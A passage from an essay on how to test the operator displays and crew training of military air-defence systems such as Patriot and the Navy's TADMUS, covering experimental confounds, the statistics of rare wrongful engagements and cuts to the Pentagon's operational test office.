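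In 1998, the Navy ran five teams with the display alone, mainly to refine the procedure. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare these teams' teamwork with that of the other groups. That could give a partial answer, but the five teams took part earlier and their members were not randomly assigned. Instructors also used the display in the training, replaying scenarios on it and pausing at critical moments to discuss what the team should have done.

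Patriot shows how closely design and training are linked outside the laboratory. After 2003 the Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the battery engages a track. Hawley, who worked on the change, writes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that it had the same effect as keeping launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. When turned on, Weapon Safe should stop the battery from firing simply because the crew has made the launchers ready. But each design change also altered how crews used the system, so they needed new training, and Hawley found this link stronger than he had expected.

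Poor training can make the results of a display test hard to interpret. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe how a unit prepared for a user test of Patriot software meant to correct the problems of 2003. The unit completed its training events, but its crews did not meet their performance objectives. If such a crew shoots down a simulated friendly aircraft, testers can't tell whether the software or the training caused the error.

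Testers can avoid this by requiring every crew to reach a set standard before the trial and then assigning crews to displays at random. But that shows how the display works for well-prepared crews. Testers also need to include crews who have taken only the ordinary course, because crews like these will use the weapon.

### What officers want and what helps them

Galliott and Wyatt surveyed future military officers about autonomous weapons. The respondents cared less about ease of use than about reliable, transparent decision-making by the machine and a meaningful way to monitor it. The features they considered included a description of the machine's planned actions, confirmation that it had understood a command, and its level of confidence in its decisions.

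This can help identify what might make officers refuse to use a weapon or what information they would miss, but it can't show that any of these features would improve their decisions. In Gardony's experiment, soldiers who saw the machine's estimates made no fewer errors overall. A confirmation that the machine has interpreted a command correctly seems more likely to help, since it could reveal a mode error before the weapon acts, but it also needs testing.

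The Navy also collected opinions during TADMUS. *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) compared display options by asking people to judge them. The designers later dropped Comparison to Norms, which used coloured squares to show how well a track matched known threats, because officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended. Dropping it was reasonable because an unused display can't help officers, but irritation would be a poor reason to drop a warning that interrupts them at the right moment.

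### What each kind of test can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task | Whether one feature causes a change in behaviour | Crews, expertise and real danger |
| Simulator | How trained crews handle rare or dangerous events | Fear of death, and faults the simulator's designers didn't know about |
| Field exercise | Whether the display works with real radios, sensors and tired people | Enough repetitions of a rare mistake, and real attacks |
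| Combat investigation | That a particular failure can happen, and in what circumstances | How often it happens, and what another display would have done |

Investigations are the best source of test scenarios. Few designers would have thought of a receiver set to the wrong distance, or a message held up in software, before the Flight 655 and Gettysburg incidents. But investigators know the outcome and mostly see cases that went wrong, so they miss the crew that had the same bad display and held fire because somebody asked a good question.

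A laboratory experiment can isolate the suspected cause of an operator's mistake, and a simulator can show whether trained crews still make it. Field exercises need real equipment, because a warning that works in a simulator may arrive too late over a crowded datalink. Disagreements between the methods are also informative. If a display helps students but not experienced crews, the students may be learning something from it that the crews already know.

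Every test should vary its events so that the crew can't predict them. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot simulations to include "unbriefed surprises", meaning events the crew hasn't been told about. If every exercise contains one friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, crews will soon learn to look for it, and they may improve in the test without improving in a war.

### Errors too rare to see

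Suppose crews go through 300 simulated engagements, each with a harmless aircraft on the screen, and never fire on one. If the true rate of wrongful engagement is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95 percent confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1 percent. (For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number gives nearly the same answer.) A battery that wrongly engaged 1 percent of harmless aircraft would fire on ten out of every 1,000.

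In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down about one coalition aircraft per 20,000 sorties. To show with 95% confidence that a new console does better, testers would need about 60,000 trials without a mistake, which would take 5,000 hours at five minutes each.

Even the 1 percent figure requires trials that are independent and representative. If they aren't, the same 300 clean results prove much less.

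| What the 300 clean trials consist of | Rate they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Independent trials in representative conditions | 1% of engagements |
| Ten crews with 30 trials each, where a crew either always makes the mistake or never does | 26% of crews |
| 297 ordinary trials and three with a faulty IFF | 63% of engagements with a faulty IFF |

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on dangerous conditions. If all 300 independent trials involve a faulty IFF and no crew fires, the rate of wrongful shots in that condition is probably below 1 percent. If the IFF fails in one engagement in 100, faulty IFF then causes less than one wrongful shot in 10,000 engagements. This method works only if the IFF's failure rate is known, and it doesn't cover causes nobody has thought of. Testers also have to mix in other trials, or crews will come to expect the fault.

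Comparing two displays takes even more trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrongful shots from 2 to 1 percent, testers need about 2,300 independent trials with each display. The Navy's display experiment had 16 runs with the new display and 16 without it, although each run contained many tracks. In small experiments, testers therefore have to measure more common events, such as misreading a height or missing a warning, and argue that these lead to wrongful shots. The argument is often reasonable, but a confidence interval for how often heights are misread doesn't measure how strong that link is.

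### Operational tests and the Pentagon's test office

In an operational test, the soldiers who will use a weapon operate it under realistic conditions. This is the best chance to find a bad interface before combat, if the testers record decisions as well as hits. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as firing decisions that come from conscious problem solving and not just from accepting the system's recommendation. Hit counts can't show whether a crew has this control, because when the software is right, a crew that approves every recommendation scores the same as one that checks them all. The test therefore has to include cases where the software is wrong.

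Recording decisions is practical. In the final TADMUS experiment, two raters used transcripts to judge whether each team had identified and responded to critical aircraft correctly and on time. The raters did not know which teams had the display, and they agreed in 97 percent of cases on average. They scored detection separately from planning and action, so a team that recognized an aircraft late would score differently from one that recognized it promptly and then did nothing. Tests of classified weapons would need cleared raters, but a public report could still give the number of harmless tracks that crews engaged.

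Public accounts of Patriot's tests are less specific. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, wrote that a user test had shown that the system "requires a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training standard". The finding is serious, comes from an independent office, and supports Hawley's complaints about training. It does not give the number of friendly aircraft that crews engaged or show whether a clearer display would have let ordinary crews cope.

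The services run most operational tests themselves, while Gilmore's old office approves test plans for major weapons and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. The office has since shrunk under a May 2025 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). Hegseth called the functions he was cutting redundant, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

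The effect on weapon interfaces is harder to establish than the cut itself, because there seems to be no public count of the tests of operator decisions that the office has since dropped or reviewed less closely. Under Directive 3000.09, the office is the one that can order testers to find out how a weapon behaves in a new operating state after a software update. With half the people and software that changes more often, it will probably examine fewer of those updates closely. The services can still run these tests without an order, but they also want the weapon delivered on time.
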